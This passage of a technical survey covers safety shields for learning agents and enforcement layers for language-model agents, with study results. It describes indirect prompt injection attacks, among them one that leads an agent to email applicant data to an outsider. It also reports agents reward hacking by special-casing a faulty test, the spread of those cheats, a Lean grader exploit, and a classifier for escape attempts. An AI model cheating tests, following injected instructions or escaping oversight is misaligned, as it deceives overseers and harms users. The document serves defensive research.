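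Suppose a vehicle is 4 metres from a wall, travelling at 3 metres per second, and the agent selects an action that holds that speed. The shield checks every half second, and the brakes can slow the vehicle at 3 metres per second squared. Holding the speed for half a second covers 1.5 metres, and braking to a stop covers another 1.5. This plan would stop the vehicle 1 metre from the wall, so the shield allows the action. Half a second later, the vehicle is 2.5 metres from the wall and the agent selects the same action. A new plan would need 3 metres, so the shield rejects the action and brakes as planned, stopping the vehicle 1 metre from the wall. The barrier function with α(h) = 0.5h would have limited the vehicle to 2 metres per second at the initial distance of 4 metres.

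The predictive shield was less restrictive here because it used the brakes' actual limits, whereas the barrier's factor of 0.5 was a cautious choice. A well-chosen barrier function can come close to those limits. The more important difference is when the hard computation happens. A barrier function takes effort to design but little computation to evaluate, whereas a predictive shield has to find or check a plan at every step, before the next action is due. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, predictive shields that withstand disturbances are often limited to linear models when the system moves fast. A late answer interrupts the agent's work but isn't dangerous in itself, because the saved plan is still available.

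The saved plan is safe only if the model bounds everything that might happen while the vehicle carries it out. Moving people and vehicles also pose a problem, because a spot that is safe to stop in now may not be safe in ten seconds. Designers often settle for the weaker requirement that the machine be at rest, or not be at fault, when a collision occurs. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires that a car not be at fault.

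### Replacement, projection and masking compared

The barrier function's smallest correction is an example of projection, and following a saved braking plan is an example of replacement. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2022, made what it describes as the first experimental comparison of projection, replacement and masking. It tested each method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds. The paper also found only 47 methods with hard guarantees among 620 articles.

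All three methods prevented every violation, while the agents without a shield still committed some after their training levelled off. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less than the other two. In these runs, replacement drew a random action from the safe set, which also helped the agent explore.

This ranking is useful history, but it is weak evidence about other machines. The pendulum has two state variables and the drone has six, and both tasks only require staying near one point. Masking was also at a disadvantage because its version for continuous actions limited the agent to a box-shaped part of the safe set. The 2026 experiments of Heck and colleagues examine which actions a shield should allow and use one method of replacement throughout, so they do not test the earlier ranking.

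### When the agent cannot see the full state

All the shields so far look up or measure the current state, which a robot can't do if its camera cannot tell a person from a coat on a hook. Carr and colleagues' shield instead keeps a list of every state the system might be in. After each action, it replaces each state on the list with all the states that could follow it, then removes those that could not have produced the new observation. It allows an action only if, whichever list results, the agent can still avoid harm with certainty.

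For the robot, the list contains both "person ahead" and "coat ahead". Driving on is safe in only one of these states, so the shield forbids it. The shield permits moving a little closer if the robot can still stop in time, and the next image may rule out one of the two states. Bob, who has to pick a straw, gets no new information before he chooses, so a shield would have had to keep him out of that situation.

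The guarantee remains absolute, but the model must now include every observation that each state can produce, as well as every possible transition. If the camera sometimes misses a person and the model leaves this out, the shield may rule out the true state. If the specification also requires the agent to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the transitions that exist, and the agent must keep trying all permitted actions. Even then, there is no guaranteed limit on how long the agent will take to reach the goal.

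The price is computation, because n states can form up to 2ⁿ different lists. Carr and colleagues' test problems were small enough for their software to compute each shield within a few minutes. They ran 5,000 training episodes in each of six grid worlds and counted the episodes with a violation, averaged over the six:

| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
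|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |

Gradual withdrawal of the shield left few violations but did not eliminate them. Giving the agent the list of possible states without a shield helped it learn faster, but it still caused violations.

A shield of this kind is as strict as the worst case requires. In one of the six grid worlds, where the agent has to evade a faster robot, the shield ruled out moves that would very rarely have led to a collision and improved the agent's results only marginally. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) handles noisy readings less strictly. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results, rather than sorting actions into allowed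 and forbidden. Suppose the agent is equally likely to drive on or turn, turning is safe, and the sensor estimates a 40 per cent chance of an obstacle ahead. The shield lowers the probability of driving on from 50 to 37.5 per cent, and the risk of a collision from 20 to 15 per cent. This makes learning smoother, because a small change in the policy never causes an abrupt change in what the shield does. But the method reduces the risk without setting an upper limit on it, and the calculation depends on the sensor's estimate being accurate.

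### Shields that learn their model

The remaining case is an environment that nobody has modelled. Tappler et al. (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, learn a probabilistic model from the agent's experience and apply Jansen and colleagues' rule to it. Earlier work kept a fixed list of transitions and updated only their probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) belongs to the same line of research.

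Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, go further and use a neural network as the model. They assume only that an expert has labeled states as safe or unsafe. From the agent's experience, the network learns to compress each screen image into a short code and to predict how the code will change after each action. Before each real action, the shield uses the network to simulate many possible futures under the agent's current policy and calculates the share that stay safe for the next n steps. If the share is high enough, the agent takes its proposed action. Otherwise, a second policy, trained to avoid violations, takes over. Because errors accumulate in long simulations, the shield stops them early and uses another network to estimate the danger beyond that point.

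What survives is a statement about the accuracy of the risk estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimate lies within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if the shield simulates at least

m = (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

futures and the model's error at each step is at most ε/n. (This δ is unrelated to the δ in the ratio rule.) For an estimate within 5 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence, m is 4,239, which a fast computer can manage. The condition on the model is much harder to meet. For a horizon of 50 steps, the learned probabilities of the next state may be off by no more than 0.001 in total, and in the basic theorem this must hold in every state.

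They also calculate how much experience would ensure such accuracy in the simplest setting, where the model is a table of counts. For an environment the size of the water tank, with 606 states and two actions, their formula requires about 4.6 trillion trials of each action in a state. This is a worst-case bound, and learning in practice needs far less, but the theorem cannot certify a model trained on a realistic amount of data. They note that accuracy may matter only in the states relevant to safety.

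Even an accurate estimate does not make the system safe, because it covers only what would happen if the agent continued with its own policy. No theorem shows that the second policy will avoid the danger once it takes over. On a small set of Atari games, the method substantially reduced violations during training compared with other safety-aware methods, and in some games it also improved the score. Some violations still occurred, almost inevitably, because the model has to learn from experience what leads to harm. Designers can collect that experience in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but the shield's accuracy then depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real machine.

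## Shielding several agents at once

The shields described so far each control one agent and treat everything else, including other machines, as part of that agent's environment. When several agents share a space or a resource, the group can cause harm even if each shield enforces its own specification. Suppose five machines, each run by a learned agent, draw power from a line that can carry 100 kilowatts, and each machine has a shield that limits it to 30. If all five draw 30 kilowatts, each machine is within its limit, but the total load of 150 kilowatts exceeds the line's capacity.

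A limit of 20 kilowatts each protects the line, but a machine running alone can't go above 20 even though the other 80 kilowatts are unused. How much one machine can safely draw depends on what the others are drawing. If each machine can draw 0, 10, 20 or 30 kilowatts, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, of which 903 stay within the line's capacity. The 20-kilowatt limit allows only 243 of them, and no other set of fixed limits allows more.

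### One shield for the whole group

A central shield checks the joint action, the list of actions all the agents propose at one step. On the power line it would allow all 903 safe combinations. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) compute such a shield by solving the usual safety game with all the agents treated as a single player. If a joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and penalises the agents it overrides. In their example, two agents stand next to each other in a corridor. If the blue agent stays put and the orange agent tries to move into its cell, the shield makes the orange agent stay and penalises it. The model only has to track the distance between the agents, so the shield needs no map.

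The computation a central shield needs grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five possible moves each, two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have almost 10 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the central shield on four grid maps with two agents each. It prevented every collision, and the agents earned more reward than unshielded ones on three of the maps. They could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps. The design also needs constant communication, because every agent has to submit its action and wait for the shield's output before each move.

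### Shields that each cover one area

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' second design, factored shielding, divides the space into blocks and gives each block its own shield. On the grid maps, each block is three cells by three. A shield controls whichever agents are in its block, so its size depends on how many agents the block can hold at once, not on the total number of agents.

Crossing the border between two shields is difficult because an agent must request permission from one to leave and from the next to join. If either request is denied, the agent takes a default safe action, such as staying where it is. An agent that asked to leave may therefore still be there at the next step, so each shield must keep other agents out of that agent's cell until it has gone.

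This design handled four agents moving through an open space. Over 20,000 training episodes, the shielded agents never collided, while unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in another. Waiting at borders can slow the agents down. On one grid map, the average reward after training was 38 with factored shields and 74 with a central one. Agents still must communicate with their block's shield, and neighbouring shields with each other. The method also depends on agents being spread out, since a block that may contain all of them needs a shield as large as the central one. It does not help with the power line, where all five machines share one limit.

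### One shield per agent

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove communication altogether. They first compute a central shield and then split it into separate ones. For each state of the central shield, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one safe joint action, and permit each agent only its part of it.
2. Take another action of one agent and form every combination of it with the actions already permitted to the others.
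3. Permit the new action if all these combinations are safe and every agent can still work out the shield's next state from what it observes.
4. Repeat until the algorithm has tried every action of every agent.

The observation condition in step 3 matters because an agent may be unable to see what the others did. If no water flows through another agent's valve, the valve may be closed, or open with nothing coming through. If the shield's next state depends on which is true, an agent's separate shield could not determine that state.

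The result depends on the starting action and on the order in which the algorithm considers the agents. In the power line example, starting with every machine at 20 kilowatts produces the 20-kilowatt limit. Starting with every machine off gives the first three machines limits of 30 kilowatts and the fourth a limit of 10, and the fifth is never allowed to draw power. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving some agents right of way. Their algorithm can shuffle the order from state to state, but the power line has only one state.

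On the grid maps, splitting the central shield ruled out few additional joint actions because agents restrict each other only when they are close together. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the separate shields allowed 22.07. Computing the central shield took about five minutes on a laptop, and splitting it took under 30 seconds. Splitting takes time proportional to the size of the central shield, which grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the method saves communication but not computation.

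No agent with either kind of shield committed a violation, and neither group consistently earned more reward than the other. In another task, two agents had momentum but could observe only their relative position. From random starting positions, unshielded agents averaged 116 violations per 100 test episodes. Both kinds of shield inferred the speed from successive positions and prevented every violation. The model was also hard to write, and Melcer and colleagues went through several versions with "subtle but serious bugs". Their method requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant facts, a restriction they address in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024).

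### Shields that rely on each other's promises

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) avoids the central shield by letting each agent's shield assume properties that other shields enforce. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, a long-standing way to verify a large system in parts. The notation ⟨A⟩C⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G as long as assumption A holds.

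The main example is a line of ten cars. Learned agents drive the nine at the back, and the front car moves unpredictably. Each agent must keep its car less than 200 metres behind the car ahead without hitting it. No shield for a car in the middle can guarantee this by itself, because the car behind may hit it. In the model, a collision makes both cars uncontrollable, so the car that was hit can no longer keep the required distance from the one ahead. Its shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not hit it. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield's guarantee needs no such assumption. That guarantee makes the assumption true for the next car, and the same reasoning applies to each agent in turn up the line.

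Separate shields are much faster to compute than a central one. For three cars and a maximum gap of 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, Brorholt and colleagues stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. One local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use copies of it. The cars exchange no messages while driving, because the designers decide in advance what each car must guarantee.

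The order of the promises is essential. Suppose two cars approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each promises to stay off it as long as the other does. If both drive onto the bridge at the same moment, they crash, but neither has broken its promise, because each promised to stay off only while the other did. Brorholt and colleagues rule out circular promises by numbering the agents and letting each rely only on those with lower numbers.

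Some tasks need promises in both directions. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) ensure that circular promises are sound by checking them all at once. Their software translates each agent's promise into an automaton and combines these automata with the model of the environment. It then eliminates states, as in the safety game, and keeps a state only if there is a non-empty list of actions for each agent such that every combination of actions from these lists leads to another kept state. The promises pass if the starting state remains and the promises together imply the group's specification.

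The proof is by induction over time. The group starts in a state where nobody has broken a promise, and any combination of permitted actions leads to another such state. The two cars at the bridge would fail the second condition if both their lists included "drive on", because the cars would crash if both drove on. The software would have to remove "drive on" from at least one car's list.

In one of Adalat and colleagues' tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, its shield has to keep it out of every doorway, because another agent might step off its plate. If the other two agents' shields make them stay on their plates, the runner can go through. In three of the six tasks tested, the specification allowed no separate shields without promises. In the other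 three, promises raised the reward close to that of agents under a central shield. The search for suitable promises tried up to 12,001 sets in the largest cases and approved up to 390.

On the power line, the promises could form a rota. In any hour, three machines may each draw up to 30 kilowatts, one may draw up to 10 and one stays off, and the roles rotate every hour. Over five hours, each machine can use 100 kilowatt-hours, the same as under a constant limit of 20 kilowatts, but it can run at full power for three of those hours. The shields need only a shared clock. However, a machine can't use the line in its "off" hour even when the others are idle, because its shield would need information about them to allow that.

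### An agent outside the scheme

All these guarantees depend on every agent staying within its permitted actions. If four machines keep to 20 kilowatts and a fifth without a shield draws 30, the load is 110 kilowatts. In the line of cars, an unshielded car can hit the one ahead, whose shield was designed on the assumption that this would not happen. The guarantee then fails for every car further forward, but the cars behind the unshielded one keep their guarantees because they rely only on cars further back. If the promises are circular, every agent loses its guarantee, because the proof covers all the agents together. An update that changes what one agent's shield permits can have the same effect as removing the shield.

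Designers can handle a known outsider by treating it as part of the environment, as Brorholt and colleagues do with the front car. If the fifth machine can draw at most 30 kilowatts, the other four are safe with limits of 17.5 kilowatts each. The more the fifth machine can draw, the lower the other limits must be, and if nothing limits its draw, no limit on the others protects the line.

Shielding only some of the agents may still reduce the danger. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) applies probabilistic logic shields, which make risky actions less likely without forbidding them, to groups in which at least one agent has a shield. An agent can also fall outside a scheme's guarantee because of when it acts. *VACS* (2026) extends assume-guarantee shields to language-model agents that exchange messages, but its guarantee holds only if they act in synchronised rounds.

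### Deadlock and unequal treatment

Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor may both stop and wait forever. Their shields have worked, because a specification against collisions does not require either robot to reach its goal. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) defines this kind of deadlock as a robot having zero control input before it reaches its goal. Melcer and colleagues prove that their shields are "deadlock-free" in the weaker sense that some joint action is always permitted, though that action may be to stand still.

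Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show how much the choice of shield affects progress. They placed two agents on a small grid with nine obstacles and had them choose at random among their permitted moves. The strict shield often kept the agents where they were, while the looser one made fuller use of what each agent could see:

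| Shield | How far agents see | Collisions | Shield has no safe action to offer | Both reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| Strict | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Looser | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| Looser | nothing | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |

The last row shows a different failure, in which agents that see nothing may reach a point where their shields cannot identify any action as safe. The designers then need a fallback.

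One remedy for deadlock is to decide which robots give way. Fixed priorities do this but always favour the same robots. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) uses a table of numbers to set how far each robot yields to each of the others, and derives conditions on the table that rule out deadlock. *LIVEPOINT* instead changes the robots' velocities slightly so that the robots do not block each other. The proof that a suitable change exists and is unique assumes that no two robots have identical velocities.

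Even without deadlock, a shield may make most of its corrections to a few agents. Suppose all five machines ask for 30 kilowatts. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' rule of changing as few actions as possible leaves three requests alone and cuts the other two to a total of 10 kilowatts. Taking 10 kilowatts from each machine would be more even, but the rule forbids it because it changes five actions instead of two. If the shield breaks ties in a fixed order, the same two machines are cut every time. They also receive all the penalties, so training may teach them to ask for less while the other three learn that asking for the maximum works. Whoever writes the tie-breaking rule is therefore allocating power as well as protecting the line, and has a larger part in the outcome than the designer of a single local shield. Designers can detect the problem by recording interventions separately for each agent,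 and can reduce it by rotating the order.

### Harm from permitted actions

A rule about the total easily prevents the overload on the power line, but other harms arise from different actions by different agents and don't show up in any total. The leak through a shared folder, for example, can also happen when two agents each have their own automaton for Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file. One agent reads a file and copies it into the folder. The other, whose automaton has recorded no file being read, emails the folder's contents to a client. Both automata are in permitted states, but the file has left the office. To prevent this, designers need either one automaton that tracks the whole group or labels that count opening the folder as reading the file.

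Small risks add up across agents, as they do across steps. But the agents may not be independent, because they can learn from one another's work.

### When agents copy a rejected action

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 language-model agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. In most experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code submissions, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

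Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams with a shared record, 94 per cent of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Most agents still copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected from the start. One likely reason is that the record contained code that passed a test every honest solution had failed.

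In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. This figure alone does not show how much the rejected cheat contributed, because agents with an empty record cheated in 6 per cent of cases in one condition and 44 per cent in another, where the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The experiments that changed only the label are better evidence that a rejected cheat still spreads.

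Blocking an action, then, does not stop other agents from trying it. This does no harm if every agent has a shield that always recognises the action, because the shields block the copies too. But a shield that relies on an imperfect classifier misses more attempts when there are more of them. Suppose a group makes 1,000 submissions and its reviewer misses one cheat in 172. If 6 per cent of submissions are cheats, the reviewer misses 0.35 on average, and if 34 per cent are, it misses about 2. Even one miss can be harmful, because it enters the record as accepted work. When agents running the study's main model could see one accepted cheat, 96 per cent of them cheated.

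The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside Vaid's experiments, in which agents were proving theorems in Lean. One agent discovered that the grader's filter let it redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven statement trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution in judging from real incidents how strongly behaviour spreads. In one incident, agents probably found the message board that carried the exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

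The experiments tested a reviewer that labelled finished work and left it visible, whereas a shield stops an action before it takes effect and need not show it to anyone. Vaid did not test whether the seemingly obvious precaution of deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used the same OpenAI model. Results also varied between models. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated.

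A shield could also warn the other agents when it blocks something. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule. When the record carried no labels, this warning reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning.

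## Enforcement layers for language-model agents

Vaid's agents wrote code and exchanged messages, but language-model agents can also send emails, search databases and issue refunds. The model in such an agent reads a request, calls a tool and uses the result to choose the next call, until it treats the task as finished. A tool is a software function with a name and arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient and a message. An enforcement layer checks each call before it takes effect.

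Language-model agents lack some of what shields for robots and water tanks rely on. The tank's controller can only open or close a valve, but an agent can write any text in an email and give any program to a tool that runs code. Nobody has a model of how customers, websites and colleagues might respond to every possible message, so designers cannot compute a winning region. Many rules also depend on what a text means, such as Ray's rule against emailing personal information.

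Most enforcement layers therefore check whether the next call obeys the rules, without proving that a safe action will remain available afterwards. This is less of a problem for office work than for driving, because an office agent can usually stop without doing harm. Stopping can still do harm, for example after the agent has charged a customer but before it has placed the order.

Researchers most often test these layers against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or database for the agent to read and carry out. The attack success rate is the share of these attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

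### The reference monitor

In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that allows or blocks each access to a protected resource. Since the 1970s, engineers have required that every access pass through it, that the programs it controls be unable to alter it, and that it be small enough to verify.

Agents make the first requirement hard to meet. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an enforcement layer that can run as a proxy, a separate program that relays tool calls. The proxy requires no change to the agent, but it cannot check calls to the agent's built-in tools, which never reach it. The layer can check those calls too if it is installed as a library inside the agent's program. A tool that runs code leaves a larger gap. The layer can inspect the code beforehand, but the running program can open files and network connections without making another tool call.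 Designers have to control that access through the operating system or run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited outside access.

To meet the second requirement, designers must keep the rules, any stored totals and the tools' passwords out of the agent's reach. This is harder when the enforcement layer is a library in the same program as the agent, particularly if the agent can run code there.

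Ordinary code that compares a call with a list of rules can meet the third requirement. It can be short, and it gives the same answer every time, so engineers can test it thoroughly or prove it correct. A language model can judge meaning, but it has billions of parameters and nobody can verify it in this way. Hostile text in the material it judges may also influence its answer. Several systems combine the two, but their guarantees cover only the decisions that ordinary code makes.

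### Rules that ordinary code executes

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. For example, a rule for a banking agent might run before any transfer and ask the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the task, carry out a preset action, or have the model reconsider its plan. The conditions are Python functions, so ordinary code evaluates them unless a designer chooses to call a model. The layer guarantees the chosen response whenever the conditions hold, but someone has to write conditions that match the danger.

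Wang and colleagues first tested handwritten rules. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. In two categories, which accounted for 58 attempts, the programs lacked the flaw the instruction asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent of attempts. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

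The rules stopped every dangerous task in ten hazard categories for a simulated household robot, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The rules also prevented every violation in eight simulated driving scenarios. Loading a rule and checking its conditions took less than 5 milliseconds, while an average run of the coding agent took about 25 seconds.

The test conditions were favourable because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set. The test shows that the language can express useful rules with little overhead, but designers of a real system have to think of the risks themselves. For instance, the robot's rule against pouring liquids relies on a list of objects that can safely get wet.

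Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool call based on its arguments. Progent checks the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent needs permission to read emails and post messages. If one of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the policy should still not allow the agent to forward it.

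To control such changes, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions on numbers, text and other data can all hold at once. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The solver checks whether a new policy P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, and any other change needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if hostile text misleads the model that writes the policy. In the tests, only 6 per cent of changes needed approval.

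In tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on Agent Security Bench. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. Shi and colleagues do not report how much delay Progent adds.

These headline figures come from runs that approved every change automatically, to imitate a careless user. They measure how well the model wrote policies, not the guarantee against unapproved growth in permissions. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. The evaluation excluded two attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because no rule about tools would distinguish that booking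 from a proper one.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's result could loosen those policies. The solver's check answers the objection about hostile text if someone carefully reviews the proposed changes. The objection about correct and complete policies applies to every rule-based layer, as a limit on refunds illustrates.

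### A refund rule with memory

Suppose a company lets an agent give refunds of up to $200 each, and the agent gives the same customer five refunds of $150. Every call obeys the rule, but the company pays out $750. Progent's rules contain conditions on the arguments of a single call, and such conditions cannot limit the total across calls.

If the company wants to limit its loss to $200 per customer per day, the layer has to keep a running total. Let T(c) be the amount already refunded to customer c today. The layer allows a refund of a dollars only if

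a > 0 and T(c) + a ≤ 200

and then adds a to T(c). Four requests from one customer show the difference:

| Refund requested | Limit per refund | Running total before | Rule with running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | allow | $0 | allow |
| $150 | allow | $150 | block |
| $50 | allow | $150 | allow |
| $10 | allow | $200 | block |

Under the new rule, the original five $150 requests would lead to one refund and four refusals. The condition a > 0 prevents a negative refund from lowering the total. The rule is a safety property, and with amounts in whole cents its automaton needs only 20,001 states for each customer.

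Besides the total, the layer needs a reliable customer number, because one person with two accounts would otherwise get two limits. It also needs the date so it can reset the total. But resetting at midnight allows $200 in refunds at 11.59 p.m. and another $200 two minutes later. To limit refunds over any 24 hours, the layer has to store the amount and time of each refund.

The refund total must persist across conversations. AgentSpec can pass the history of the current run to a condition, which could add up the earlier refunds, but a new run starts with an empty history. If two copies of the agent run at once, both might read a total of $0 and each pay $150, so the enforcement layer has to check and update the total in one indivisible step.

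Payment systems also fail or respond late. If the layer adds to the total only after the payment succeeds, it can approve a second request without counting the first, which is still pending. It should reserve the amount before sending the payment, and release it only when the payment system confirms that no money moved. A unique number for each refund prevents a repeated message from paying the customer twice.

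Finally, the labelling function has to count everything the company regards as a refund. If that includes vouchers, the layer has to add them to the same total as other refunds, because an agent that has reached the refund limit may still be able to issue them.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

The refund rule limits what the agent can do, whatever text it reads. CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) instead prevents hostile text from influencing which tools the agent calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides the work between two models.

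A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short Python program that specifies the tool calls. This model never reads the emails or documents that the tools return. If the program needs a summary of a document, it passes the document to a quarantined model, which has no access to tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and can refuse a call that would send private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

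Control-flow integrity guarantees that the agent makes only tool calls that the program provides for. Hostile text cannot add a new call, but it can affect which branch of the program runs and can corrupt the data. For example, a document with hidden instructions might produce a false summary, which the agent then sends to the intended recipient. Designers need separate rules about data to limit such harm.

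Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetches the data, which contains an attacker's instruction, and the coordinator passes the summary to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its privileged model reads the attacker's instruction and writes a program that also emails the applicants' details to an outside address.

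The failure resembles what happens in a line of shielded cars when one car breaks a guarantee that others rely on. Each agent's guarantee assumes that its instructions are trustworthy, but no other agent ensures that they are. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on what users can ask for, the guarantee fails for any such hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data.

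The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instructions. In tests with five language models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the loss was modest for the strongest models. The experiments used no rules about data, so they tested only the control of tool calls.

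The 0.2 per cent means that running CaMeL on each agent stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark, despite the gap between agents. This protection is useful but weaker than the guarantee CaMeL gives a single agent.

### Layers that depend on a model's judgement

When a rule depends on meaning, designers can let a model decide whether an action breaks it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. If the classifier flags an attempt, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a human. This works only when the classifier recognises the attempt.

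*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) combines a model's judgements with formal logic. It uses GPT-4o to extract rules from policy documents, such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook, and translates the rules into temporal logic. When an agent proposes an action, the system finds the relevant rules. Models and other tools then decide whether statements such as "the user has given consent" are true, and software checks which rules the action would break.

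The system learns a weight for each rule from examples. It then compares how well the situation fits the weighted rules with and without the action, so a broken rule does not automatically block the action. Chen and colleagues chose this method because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing them all strictly would cause many false alarms. As a result, the logic does not guarantee that the agent will obey any particular rule.

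They tested the system on recorded runs of web agents under attack:

| Method | Correct verdicts | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask GPT-4o once, with the whole policy | 73–76% | 7–8% | 6–7 seconds |
| Ask GPT-4o about each rule | 82% | 15–18% | 75–80 seconds |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 31–34 seconds |

They also ran it alongside a live web agent, which received feedback on each step and could adjust its behaviour. Among the tasks the agent completed, the share that complied with policy rose from 47 to 65 per cent on a shopping site and from 23 to 51 per cent on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. These percentages leave out unfinished tasks, so they do not show how many tasks the agent failed to finish because of the feedback.

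*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the checking code before the agent runs. From a request such as "do not send emails outside the company", the model writes a Python function and a formal statement of what the function should do. The system clarifies ambiguities, tests the function and passes it to Nagini, a program verifier, which tries to prove that if certain conditions hold before the function runs, certain others hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.

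VeriGuard's proof covers the function but not its inputs. At run time, another model reads the agent's output and extracts the arguments, such as the recipients of an email. In an example in VeriGuard's prompt, the text gives one recipient's name but not her email address, yet the expected output includes an address for her. If the model guesses wrong, a correct function will check the wrong address. Users also have to confirm that the formal statement expresses what they meant.

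On Agent Security Bench, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero with all four models tested. Without a defence, it ranged from 50 to 64 per cent. Simply asking a language model whether each action obeyed the policy also stopped every attack, but left fewer tasks complete:

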